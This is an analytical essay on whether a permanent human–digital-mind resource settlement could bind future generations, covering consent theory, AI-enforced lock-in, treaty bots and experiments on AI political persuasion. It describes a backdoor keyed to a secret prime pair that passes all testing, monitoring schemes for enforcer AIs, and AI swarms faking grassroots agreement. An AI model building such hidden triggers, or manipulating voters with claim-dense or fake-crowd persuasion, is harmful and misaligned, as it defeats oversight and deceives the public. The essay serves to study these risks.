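The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends inherited constitutions more directly in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which limit how people can speak but also make speech possible. A generation that first had to agree on who may vote and how to count the votes might never begin governing. Holmes adds that a constitution lets one generation stop the next from selling a third generation into slavery.

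In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the law professor Jed Rubenfeld argues that self-government necessarily takes time. A person governs herself by making commitments and keeping them, even when she would prefer not to, rather than by always doing what she wants at the moment. Rubenfeld thinks that a nation is free in the same way, and that its commitments can outlast any citizen.

Rubenfeld's picture depends on treating a people as one agent over time. Someone born in 2300 will have made no promise in 2026, unlike a woman who regrets a promise she remembers making. Americans might accept the picture because they already think of themselves as one nation with a history, but humanity as a whole does not see itself that way.

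Holmes's argument does not depend on that assumption, and it applies differently to the two parts of the example settlement. Self-rule on Earth gives later people a way to make decisions, so they would have reason to be glad of it. The ban on revising the shares only takes a power away from them. His point about slavery suggests a different use for entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. People alive now could entrench a rule that forbids any generation, including their own, from permanently giving away its successors' resources.

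### Why the unborn cannot consent

People who do not yet exist cannot consent, and better polling or translation cannot change that. Someone born after the example settlement could accept or reject it as an adult, but it includes no way for her to do so. Defenders of a lasting settlement therefore need a substitute for her consent.

#### Proxies

Parents' authority to consent for their children is a weaker model than it seems for living people consenting on behalf of future ones. Parents know their child, courts can step in if they neglect her, and their authority ends when she grows up. Nobody today knows the people of 2300, and those people cannot sue. Even if proxies for future people had the same authority as parents, their consent would bind each person only until adulthood.

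A proxy for the unborn, unlike a doctor treating an unconscious patient, has no existing wishes to go by and could only judge what would be good for them. That judgement might well be right, but the argument for the settlement would then be that it is good for people, and the proxy's consent would add nothing to that argument.

Several countries have nonetheless created offices to speak for future people. A Welsh law of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner has monitored them since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer, but cannot block anything. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than a billion pounds. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had opposed it, but the first minister gave the cost and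 the environmental damage as his reasons, so it's hard to tell how much she contributed. That same year, a judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure rely on the law and described its duties as vague and aspirational.

Other offices created to represent future generations have been short-lived. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could ask for time to comment on bills, and abandoned the post after one term. In 2008 Hungary elected a commissioner who could investigate complaints, but in 2012 the government reduced the office to a deputy of the general ombudsman. Because future people cannot object to such changes, any proxy for them depends on the goodwill of the living people it is supposed to restrain.

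People can still ask for different things when they speak for future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba held workshops in which some residents spoke for themselves and others imagined living there in 2060. The second group proposed more ambitious and demanding projects. A world convention could easily ask some delegates to imagine living in the future too. Their advice would probably improve the terms, but nobody can check until 2060 whether the Yahaba group correctly guessed what residents would want then.

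#### Presumed acceptance of benefits

People born under a settlement might enjoy peace and great wealth, and one could argue that they accept the settlement by enjoying its benefits. The law professor Ilan Wurman makes a similar argument about the United States in a Federalist Society video, *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. He counts the Constitution among what Madison called improvements, for which living Americans owe a debt to the dead.

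Madison's argument that later generations owe a debt for the benefits they inherit is about fairness, like the later arguments of Hart and Rawls. It fails as an argument about consent, because nobody can turn down being born into a peaceful world. For Madison, the debt is only as large as the benefit, and later people must be able to check that it is. If humans in 2300 found that the settlement had burdened them much more than it had benefited them, Madison's argument would support their objection.

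#### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large decisions affect who is born as well as how people live. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. A settlement would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it.

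The non-identity problem appears to help the settlement's defenders. Suppose a woman born in 2300 complains that she is stuck with 0.01%. Without the settlement she would never have been born, so she would not have been richer. If her life is worth living, the settlement has not made her worse off, and she might even be glad that someone signed it.

The conclusion is hard to believe when applied to other contracts. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to have a child and hand him over as a slave. They would not otherwise have had a child, and his life as a slave is still just about worth living. The contract does not make him worse off, yet hardly anyone thinks it binds him. One explanation, from James Woodward (1986), is that an action can violate someone's rights without leaving her worse off overall. Parfit instead thought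 that a choice can be worse even if it is worse for nobody, for instance when the people who come to exist have worse lives than those who would otherwise have existed.

The non-identity problem may protect the people who sign a settlement from the complaints of descendants who would not have existed without it, but it doesn't protect those who later enforce it. A woman born in 2300 can complain about the people enforcing the terms against her in her own time. She already exists, and if the enforcement stopped, she would be the same person with more options.

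The non-identity problem also gives no reason to accept the terms in the first place, because if humans refused a settlement, the people born afterwards would owe their existence to the refusal. Nor does it apply to the 2.4 billion children alive today, who would exist either way and could be left worse off by a settlement.

### Fair shares for later people

The philosopher Michael Otsuka takes up Jefferson's problem in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). Like Locke, he thinks political authority needs the consent of the individuals it governs. Locke's way of binding later generations was to let a landowner leave his estate only to heirs who submitted to the government. Otsuka objects that this lets the dead set conditions on resources to which the living have an equal claim. In his view, people may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to have an equally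 good share, and each generation must leave behind resources at least as valuable as those it took.

Under this rule, people alive in 2026 could give up their own shares of the galaxies but not the shares of people born later. Humans might still get only a small share under Otsuka's principle if digital minds also count as people with equal claims. If there were 83 trillion digital minds, 8.3 billion humans would be entitled to about 0.01%. But that share would change as the two populations changed, whereas the example settlement fixes it permanently.

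The philosopher Axel Gosseries stresses that the living can limit what later generations do, while later generations have no power over them. Some of this is unavoidable, because every dam, debt and extinct species changes the choices later people have. Generational sovereignty therefore can't mean inheriting a world without constraints, and the hard question is which constraints are unfair. In *The Intergenerational Case for Constitutional Rigidity* (2014), Gosseries examines whether rules that are hard to change could be fair because they protect distant generations from nearer ones. The example settlement would do badly by that standard. It would restrict its signers least, since none of them could reach another galaxy anyway, and restrict their descendants more the further they could travel.

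### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions have not lasted long enough to govern many generations. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 last no more than 19 years, and that only about a fifth reach the age of 50.

The match with Jefferson's number is a coincidence. Constitutions usually end through coups, revolutions and changes of regime, and seldom because a new generation has calmly reconsidered them. The American constitution, which Jefferson's rule would have ended in 1808, during his own presidency, is still in force. Countries often replace their constitutions without ceasing to exist, so Madison's fear of having no government at all looks a little exaggerated, but the figures don't show that a constitution ought to end after 19 years.

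Elkins and his colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, involve more of the population, or go into more detail. This evidence does not support the idea that founders should forbid changes if they want their work to endure. However, it comes from constitutions that people were able to overthrow. A settlement enforced by machines might last for centuries without any of these features.

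### What would settle the dispute

Jefferson and Madison disagreed partly about facts. Madison predicted that regular revision would bring factions, falling property values and gaps in government. Researchers could test this by comparing countries and states that reopen their basic laws on a schedule with similar ones that don't, to see whether investment drops or violence rises as the date approaches. Fourteen American states periodically ask voters whether to call a constitutional convention, and the voters usually say no and little else happens. Reopening a division of power with digital minds might be far more dangerous, so a small or short agreement with them would be a better test than any state constitution.

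Another factual question is whether humans could get equally good terms later. If digital minds would offer 0.01% now and nothing in fifty years, signing a permanent agreement would be like taking on Madison's debt to repel a conquest, and later generations would probably think it had been worth it. If the offer would stay open, there is little reason to decide for them. Proxies could also become more useful if researchers found that they predict later people's views well. Researchers could test this by asking people to speak for the adults of 2040, sealing the answers and comparing them with what adults say in 2040.

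Rubenfeld thinks a nation is a single people that lives on through its members, so later members can inherit its promises. Jefferson thought generations owe each other no more than independent nations do, so later people can inherit only the results of a promise. No experiment would show which view is true of humanity. Someone unsure which is right could still object to the example settlement, because a people that governs itself by keeping its commitments must also be able to decide that one of them was a mistake.

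## Settlements that machines could enforce indefinitely

Constitutions have outlived their authors only because living people kept enforcing them. Judges interpreted them in cases the authors had never imagined, and soldiers and officials could refuse to carry them out. When enough people refused, the constitution usually fell. Any old rule still in force has therefore had the support of at least the people enforcing it.

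AI enforcers would remove that requirement. In the example settlement, treaty bots hold humans to 0.01% of the resources, and they could still be doing so in 2500 even if nobody born since the signing agreed. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot in practice change.

### How terms could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make very long-lived institutions technically possible, though they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

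The founders would begin by preserving what they meant. Writing preserves only words, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a problem created by new technology. With AGI, founders could store whole minds, either emulations of themselves or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. Suppose engineers in 2400 learned to draw energy from black holes, and nobody knew whether this counted towards humanity's share. The enforcers could start up a stored mind exactly as it was at the signing, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, whose answers would be final.

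The stored minds must also survive without errors. Computers can keep several copies of each mind and repair any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy had a one in a thousand chance of a particular error between checks, and the errors were independent, the chance that most of three copies shared it would be about three in a million. With eleven copies, it would be about one in two quadrillion.

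Errors would not be independent if all the computers were in one building, because a single earthquake could destroy them all, so the founders would also spread copies around the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy every copy. Even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs might not, because most of its worldwide damage came from dust that blocked the sun, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

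The working enforcers are harder to protect than the stored minds, because they have to keep learning about the world and their goals might change as they learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting them often to a thoroughly tested state, and having copies that know less supervise copies that know more. For important rulings, the enforcers could brief several copies of the stored judge differently and see whether they agreed. If the copies kept disagreeing, the enforcers could refuse to consider the question, or even stop the research that had raised it. The three researchers are less sure of this part than of the others, and are most confident that enforcement could last for millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up all progress would have few reasons to change.

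They also admit that constantly resetting minds would be a severe wrong if the minds were human, and might be wrong for AI systems too. This problem would be central to a settlement with digital minds, because the enforcers might have the same interests that the settlement was meant to protect. Digital minds could reasonably refuse terms that required repeatedly erasing the memories of beings like them.

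Finally, something must protect the arrangement from people who want to end it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it needs. It would stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. It could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware that may match a human brain's computing power rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost about $730 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years of progress at those rates would cut the cost to roughly 2% to 100% of world output. The researchers think much less surveillance would probably be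 enough.

### Whether a dominant institution could arise

Goldstein and Salib object that no entity in history has been a dominant institution in this sense. They think how likely lock-in is depends mainly on whether one could emerge, and they point out that elections, separated powers and individual rights all exist to prevent that. They also doubt that groups who disagree would want AI systems to enforce a bargain between them, since liberal societies already have other ways to make commitments.

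The historical point is true, but it tells us little about the future. World government has not been technically feasible for very long, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, so its absence so far is weak evidence. Some past regimes fell to foreign invasion, as Nazi Germany did after twelve years. Others fell because leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, or because their own soldiers stopped obeying. A regime with no foreign rivals, ageless leaders and machines for soldiers would face none of these dangers, and nobody has seen how long such a regime would last.

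Enforcing the example settlement also wouldn't require world domination. Digital minds with 99.99% of the resources would be far stronger than humans, even if the digital minds were divided among themselves. A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary suggested that several undying institutions with conflicting values might compete until natural selection took over. Such competition could upset the arrangements among digital minds without giving humans anything back.

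Goldstein and Salib's doubt about motives is more convincing. Treaty bots would have to be stronger than both sides to hold them to the terms. Digital minds that expected to become far richer than humans would have little reason to create enforcers stronger than themselves. They might agree only to enforcers strong enough to restrain humans, which would lock in humans but not digital minds. The objection therefore makes a settlement that binds both parties forever look less likely, but it does little to reassure the weaker party.

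### How two sides might come to trust a treaty bot

Bostrom and Shulman point out that treaty bots could enforce minority rights or a promise never to go to war, but could equally enforce a tyranny. Most would need at least human-level intelligence, because they would have to make judgements. Their ability to judge is also their main attraction, since it would let two parties agree on terms too vague for an ordinary contract, such as a duty to treat each other considerately. Treaty bots would not necessarily make agreements easier to reach.

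Two parties who distrust each other could build the bot together and make sure that both understand how it works. Bostrom and Shulman say this fails if one party can hide a flaw that the other cannot spot. The less capable party could instead design the bot and let the more capable party inspect it. This protects the less capable party from hidden flaws, but only if it can build a bot good enough for the job. In a settlement, humans would probably be the less capable party, and they might be unable either to spot hidden flaws or to build a good enough bot.

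Testing a system may not reveal how it will behave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a system that behaves well in every situation its testers can create and badly in one they can't. For example, its builder could multiply two enormous prime numbers, store the product in the system, and program it to change sides when given the two primes. Nobody else could work out the primes from the product, so no tester would ever trigger the hidden behaviour. The best remedy would be to read the system's internal workings directly. The researchers think AGI could eventually make this possible, but are significantly uncertain.

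Humans could ask other AI systems to do the inspecting, but would then have to trust those systems. Using several systems from rival developers would reduce the risk, because they are unlikely to share the same secret loyalty. But if the inspectors were digital minds, they would also be parties to the settlement. Humans could reasonably begin with treaty bots that enforced one small agreement for a few years, so that they could survive a betrayal. A good record would still not rule out a hidden flaw kept for use when more was at stake.

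### Founders who do not die

A settlement could last without any enforcement if those who made it stayed in charge. Digital minds don't age, and advances in medicine might let humans live far longer. It isn't clear how much longer lives would matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power for other reasons, while the few stable regimes change mainly when their leaders die.

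The effect on voters is easier to estimate. Even if nobody died, newcomers would outnumber the original voters after about 44 years at today's birth rate, or about 280 years at a tenth of that rate.

Jefferson complained about the dead ruling the living, but these founders would still be alive. A woman born in 2300 might be outvoted every time by signatories nearly 300 years old. She could at least argue with them, and they could change their minds, whereas a stored judge that starts afresh for every case would not remember her arguments.

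Founders might also make themselves unable to change their minds. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could give himself unshakeable faith. Founders could also choose the preferences of the digital minds they created, and perhaps of their children. The settlement would then pass every vote without rigging. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how predictable the future has become, not by whether anyone has the power to change it, because beings designed to dislike a change might never make it even if they had the power to.

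### The case for permanent terms

The strongest reason for making a settlement permanent is Bostrom and Shulman's worry that upheavals could come much more often among digital minds. If a major war breaks out once per century of experienced time, minds that think a thousand times faster than people would have one about every five weeks of calendar time. The true rate would probably be lower, because moving armies and manufacturing things would still take time. But even a tenfold increase would mean a major war every decade.

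Humans would have a further reason to want permanent terms if they expected to become the weaker side. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to resources in space could grow far larger than the others. Once it had overwhelming power, it could easily coerce them, so humans should want promises now that it cannot break later.

Digital minds might need a permanent settlement less than humans do. They would be most vulnerable at the start, when humans controlled the hardware they ran on. If humans promised not to delete them for twenty years, a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience that period as 20,000 years, which might be long enough to move somewhere humans could not reach. If so, humans would be asking for a permanent guarantee from digital minds that needed only a temporary one.

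### The case for temporary terms

Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early. They want some stability, mainly to give people time to reflect and to let the long-term future depend on what those people conclude.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period unless people reauthorize them. He thinks this matters most where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space, which would be the main subjects of a settlement.

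His best precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members made interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought them into force in 1973. He says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The renegotiation also went fairly well for those countries. The American member had begun with about 61% of the shares, and the permanent agreement capped any one member's votes at 40%. But the other countries had more to bargain with by then because they had become richer and more capable, whereas humans might have less each time they renegotiate with digital minds.

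MacAskill suggests measuring a settlement's term either in ordinary years or by how much computation has taken place. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would experience twenty years in about a week, so a term of twenty years of its experience would be far too short for humans. Total computation is little better if the number of computers is growing. If the computation done each year kept doubling, a settlement set to end after a hundred times the computation of its first year would end in its seventh year. Ordinary years suit humans better, although digital minds might find twenty of them far too long to live with a mistake.

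A time limit can also fail if rulers use a short period of secure power to gain ever longer ones, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He adds that a group might lock in more over time, at first securing only its hold on power and later entrenching particular laws. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent. Digital minds that held nearly all the resources under a twenty-year settlement could use those years to make sure that its expiry changed nothing.

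Settling space could make a temporary division of it permanent. MacAskill notes that if star systems are easy to defend and hard to attack, whoever gets them first may keep them indefinitely. Once digital minds had settled 99.99% of the galaxies within reach, humans could not take them back even if the agreement lapsed. A sunset clause would therefore have little effect unless the two sides also agreed not to send settlers before it expired.

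### Asking the voters again

The two sides could keep a settlement in force and regularly ask people whether they wanted to reopen it, instead of letting it expire. Michigan asks its voters this question about its constitution every 16 years. WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if its time for a constitutional convention* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the interval. A serious fault in the structure of the government would take a few years to notice, and after 16 years people could judge whether the structure was working.

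On 3 November 2026 Michigan voters refused to call a constitutional convention, as they had in 1978, 1994 and 2010. With 16% of the vote counted, about 76% had voted no, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). That early count suggests a heavier defeat than in 2010, when 66.6% voted no, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan's November ballot* (2026). Voters will be asked again in 2042.

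Other states have had similar results. Alaska asks its voters every ten years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2022 they overwhelmingly said no after one opposition group raised more than $4.5 million, according to AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. New York asks every twenty years, and in 2017 unions, environmental groups and officials of both main parties campaigned successfully against a convention, according to Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down*.

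One could take these votes as consent, since people had an easy chance to reopen their basic law and declined. This is much better evidence than silence. But voters may also fear what a convention would do. Opponents in Michigan warned that special interests could use it to undo changes that voters had approved, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026). Supporters in Alaska answered such fears by saying that any changes would have to go back to the voters, but they still lost. Michigan's voters approved new limits on political donations by a huge margin on the same day they rejected a convention, so they evidently wanted some changes but preferred to make them one at a time.

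Age seems to matter as well. CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* describes a poll of likely voters, taken a month before the Michigan vote, in which 26% overall favoured a convention, but 45% of those aged 18 to 29 did. This fits the worry that older voters can most easily outvote the people with the best claim to reopen old terms. If people lived for centuries, the young would be an even smaller minority.

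The counting rule can also defeat a majority. In 1958, 57% of those who answered Michigan's question voted for a convention, but the rule then required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1958)*. More than 200,000 people must have voted but left the question blank, which had the same effect as voting no. The state later changed the rule, and in 1961 voters approved the convention that wrote the present constitution. The device can work, but it has seldom led to revision. According to an account published by Michigan Business Network, no state has been through the process since Rhode Island in 1986.

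Michigan's voters can also change their constitution without anyone else's permission, and the old one remains in force if they don't. A vote to reopen a settlement would only begin a negotiation, and what humans got from it would depend on what happened if the two sides could not agree.

### How dependence lowers the value of leaving

Suppose a settlement lasts twenty years at a time, and either side can refuse to renew it. With an agreement, the two sides could produce a total of 100. Without one they produce less, because they stop cooperating and spend resources guarding against each other. In a simple bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash developed in 1950, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

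At first, humans run the power stations and own most of the factories, so they would manage fairly well without an agreement. Over the next decades, digital minds take over farming, medicine and electricity because they do these jobs better. Nobody breaks any promises. The figures below are invented.

| Negotiation | Humans without a deal | Digital minds without a deal | Humans' share with a deal |
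|---|---|---|---|
| First signing | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| After 20 years | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| After 40 years | 1 | 90 | 5.5 |
| After 60 years | 0 | 99 | 0.5 |

At the first signing, a deal saves 60, so humans get their 30 plus another 30. Sixty years later they have the same legal right to refuse, but refusing would leave them with nothing, while the digital minds would lose only 0.5. The right is therefore worth almost nothing to humans, and they get less at each renewal even if they negotiate perfectly.

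This doesn't mean humans should have accepted permanent terms. Suppose the total grows tenfold every twenty years, from 100 to 100,000. Over the four periods humans would get 60, 300, 550 and 500, or 1,410 altogether. A permanent share would have to be about 1.3% to match this. The 0.01% in the example settlement would give them about 11. With these numbers a renewable settlement is far better for humans, even though they become almost completely dependent. A permanent share would catch up only if renewals continued long after humans had lost nearly all their bargaining power, or if the digital minds stopped negotiating.

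Humans could also slow the decline. In this model, each extra point they could secure without a deal raises their share of the deal by half a point. If they kept enough farms, clinics and generators of their own to raise the 1 in the third row to 7, their share would rise from 5.5 to 8.5. That would be worth doing if they gave up less than 3 points to do it, but voters who could get better food and medicine from digital minds would probably see it as waste.

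The model may be too pessimistic about human power. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the threat of revolt will disappear, since new technology might give ordinary people very destructive weapons. Such weapons would lower what digital minds could expect without a deal and so raise the share humans get. But relying on this would be dangerous, and digital minds would have every reason to disarm humans while a settlement was in force.

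### Terms that either side can reopen

Digital minds could also reopen a renewable settlement, and after the first few decades they would have more to gain from doing so. A clause meant to let later humans ask for more resources might instead let digital minds ask for Earth. If the whole agreement expired every twenty years, human self-rule would end too unless both sides renewed the agreement.

One solution is to make some terms permanent and others temporary. The permanent terms could protect humans from attack and digital minds from deletion, guarantee human self-rule, and set a minimum human share of resources. Everything above that minimum would be open to revision. Humans could also ask for the sole right to reopen the division of resources. Digital minds would want something in return, and humans would have the most to offer at the first signing, so they would do better to ask for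 this right then than at a later renewal.

Someone would still have to enforce the permanent part, probably with treaty bots. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good to build institutions that allow change only through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes. Treaty bots that worked as intended could make sure that humans got to vote on the terms every twenty years. But a no vote would mean little unless humans could manage without the digital minds. That would require humans to keep training their own farmers, doctors and engineers through decades in which digital minds did that work better.

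## How far AI systems can change public opinion

Digital minds would have a reason to try to change voters' opinions before a decision on a settlement, whether it is permanent and decided once or renewable and decided repeatedly. If they succeeded, the result would be shaped opinion, meaning public opinion that one party to an agreement has deliberately changed before the other party decides. Nobody can yet test how persuasive future digital minds will be, but researchers have had chatbots argue about politics with tens of thousands of people.

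### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a chat of about nine minutes moved opinion toward the model's position by an average of 9.4 points. That average could reflect small shifts in most people or complete changes of mind in a few.

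In British experiments, a conversation with an AI model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were far larger, so their estimate is probably more reliable.

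Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How a company refined a model afterwards mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about equal size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to pick, from a dozen possible replies, the one it predicted would change a person's mind most. With this addition, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI may therefore be available to far more people than the few companies that build the largest models.

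Giving the models personal information, which many people worry will let AI systems tailor arguments to each voter, added only about 0.4 points in these experiments. Telling models to supply facts and evidence helped much more. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was only 62% when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5, but about 30% of its claims would be wrong. The errors may be only a by-product of making models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive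 than one that wasn't.

### Voters in real campaigns

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots during actual campaigns, on votes that people had been hearing about for months rather than on political issues in a survey. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

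The chatbots also moved people who supported the opposing candidate. Smithsonian magazine reported that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, these shifts averaged about ten points. According to Scientific American, the largest shift was among about 500 people who talked to the bots, probably in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai put the effect in that test in double digits.

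One plausible explanation is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Harris and Trump, whereas few had thought much about psychedelic drugs. Most people know even less about settlements with digital minds. If familiarity makes voters harder to persuade, AI's influence on a first vote on a settlement would be closer to its influence on the Massachusetts measure than on the presidential race.

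### Chatbots against expert humans

Moving opinion by ten points is less alarming if a good human campaigner could do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. Participants didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders argued over the same ten policy issues, and the best could win up to £1,000.

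| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 points |
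| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation, partly with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| Six leading AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 points |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans.

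Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters. The AI systems answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

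The number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was untrue. So a fast, well-informed debater might be persuasive partly because nobody has time to check their claims, and this advantage would be extreme for a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. Thinking faster still might not help it much, because people read only a few words a second.

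The people in the study were strangers who exchanged text and never met in person. A voter's doctor, sister or priest might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

### From opinions to actions

A vote on a settlement would record what people do, which often differs from what they say. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, to test whether chatbots affect behaviour. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot for about seven minutes were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

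The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A campaign for a settlement would probably need one kind of persuasion to win over doubters and another to get supporters to vote.

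Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations in their contest between AI and humans. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. It is easy to give away pennies one has just received, though, and people might be more careful with a vote about humanity's future.

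### How quickly the effects fade

The researchers contacted the participants in that contest again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

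This fits the earlier results, since GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments had shrunk to between 36% and 42% of its original size after a month. The one exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which 53 people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and the shifts grew over the next two weeks. With so few people and such a short follow-up, it is weak evidence against the general pattern.

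If the effects of AI persuasion fade, voters would be protected in a system that lets them change their minds, because a government that won an election through persuasion would face them again after the effect had worn off. They would be much less protected in a single vote on permanent terms, because the shift in opinion would only have to last until polling day.

AI systems could also reach everyone in time much more easily than human canvassers could. The median chat in the contest lasted 14 minutes. Giving one to each of the world's 5.9 billion adults in the week before a vote would take about 34 million canvassers working 40 hours each, or AI systems running about 8 million conversations at once.

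### Fake crowds

Digital minds, or people using AI on their behalf, could also influence voters without talking to them directly. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that run fake accounts on social media. They define a swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Bostrom, who also treats AI persuasion as a danger in his proposals for digital minds, is one of the paper's 22 contributors.

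People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm of AI agents could join farming forums, church groups and student chats under different names and spend a year giving each group its own reasons to favour a settlement. Members would then see what looked like agreement among people who had nothing else in common. Earlier fake accounts were easier to catch because they posted similar messages at similar times.

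So far this is a forecast. The best-studied older case, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, is a reason for caution because 1% of users saw 70% of its posts and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the cost and speed of human staff limited the campaign, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. They say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Opponents of a settlement could run swarms too, and voters who learned that both sides had done so might stop believing strangers online, even honest ones.

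### Influence through everyday tools

AI systems may influence people's opinions even when people only want help with writing. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. The people who used it leaned towards that answer in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards.

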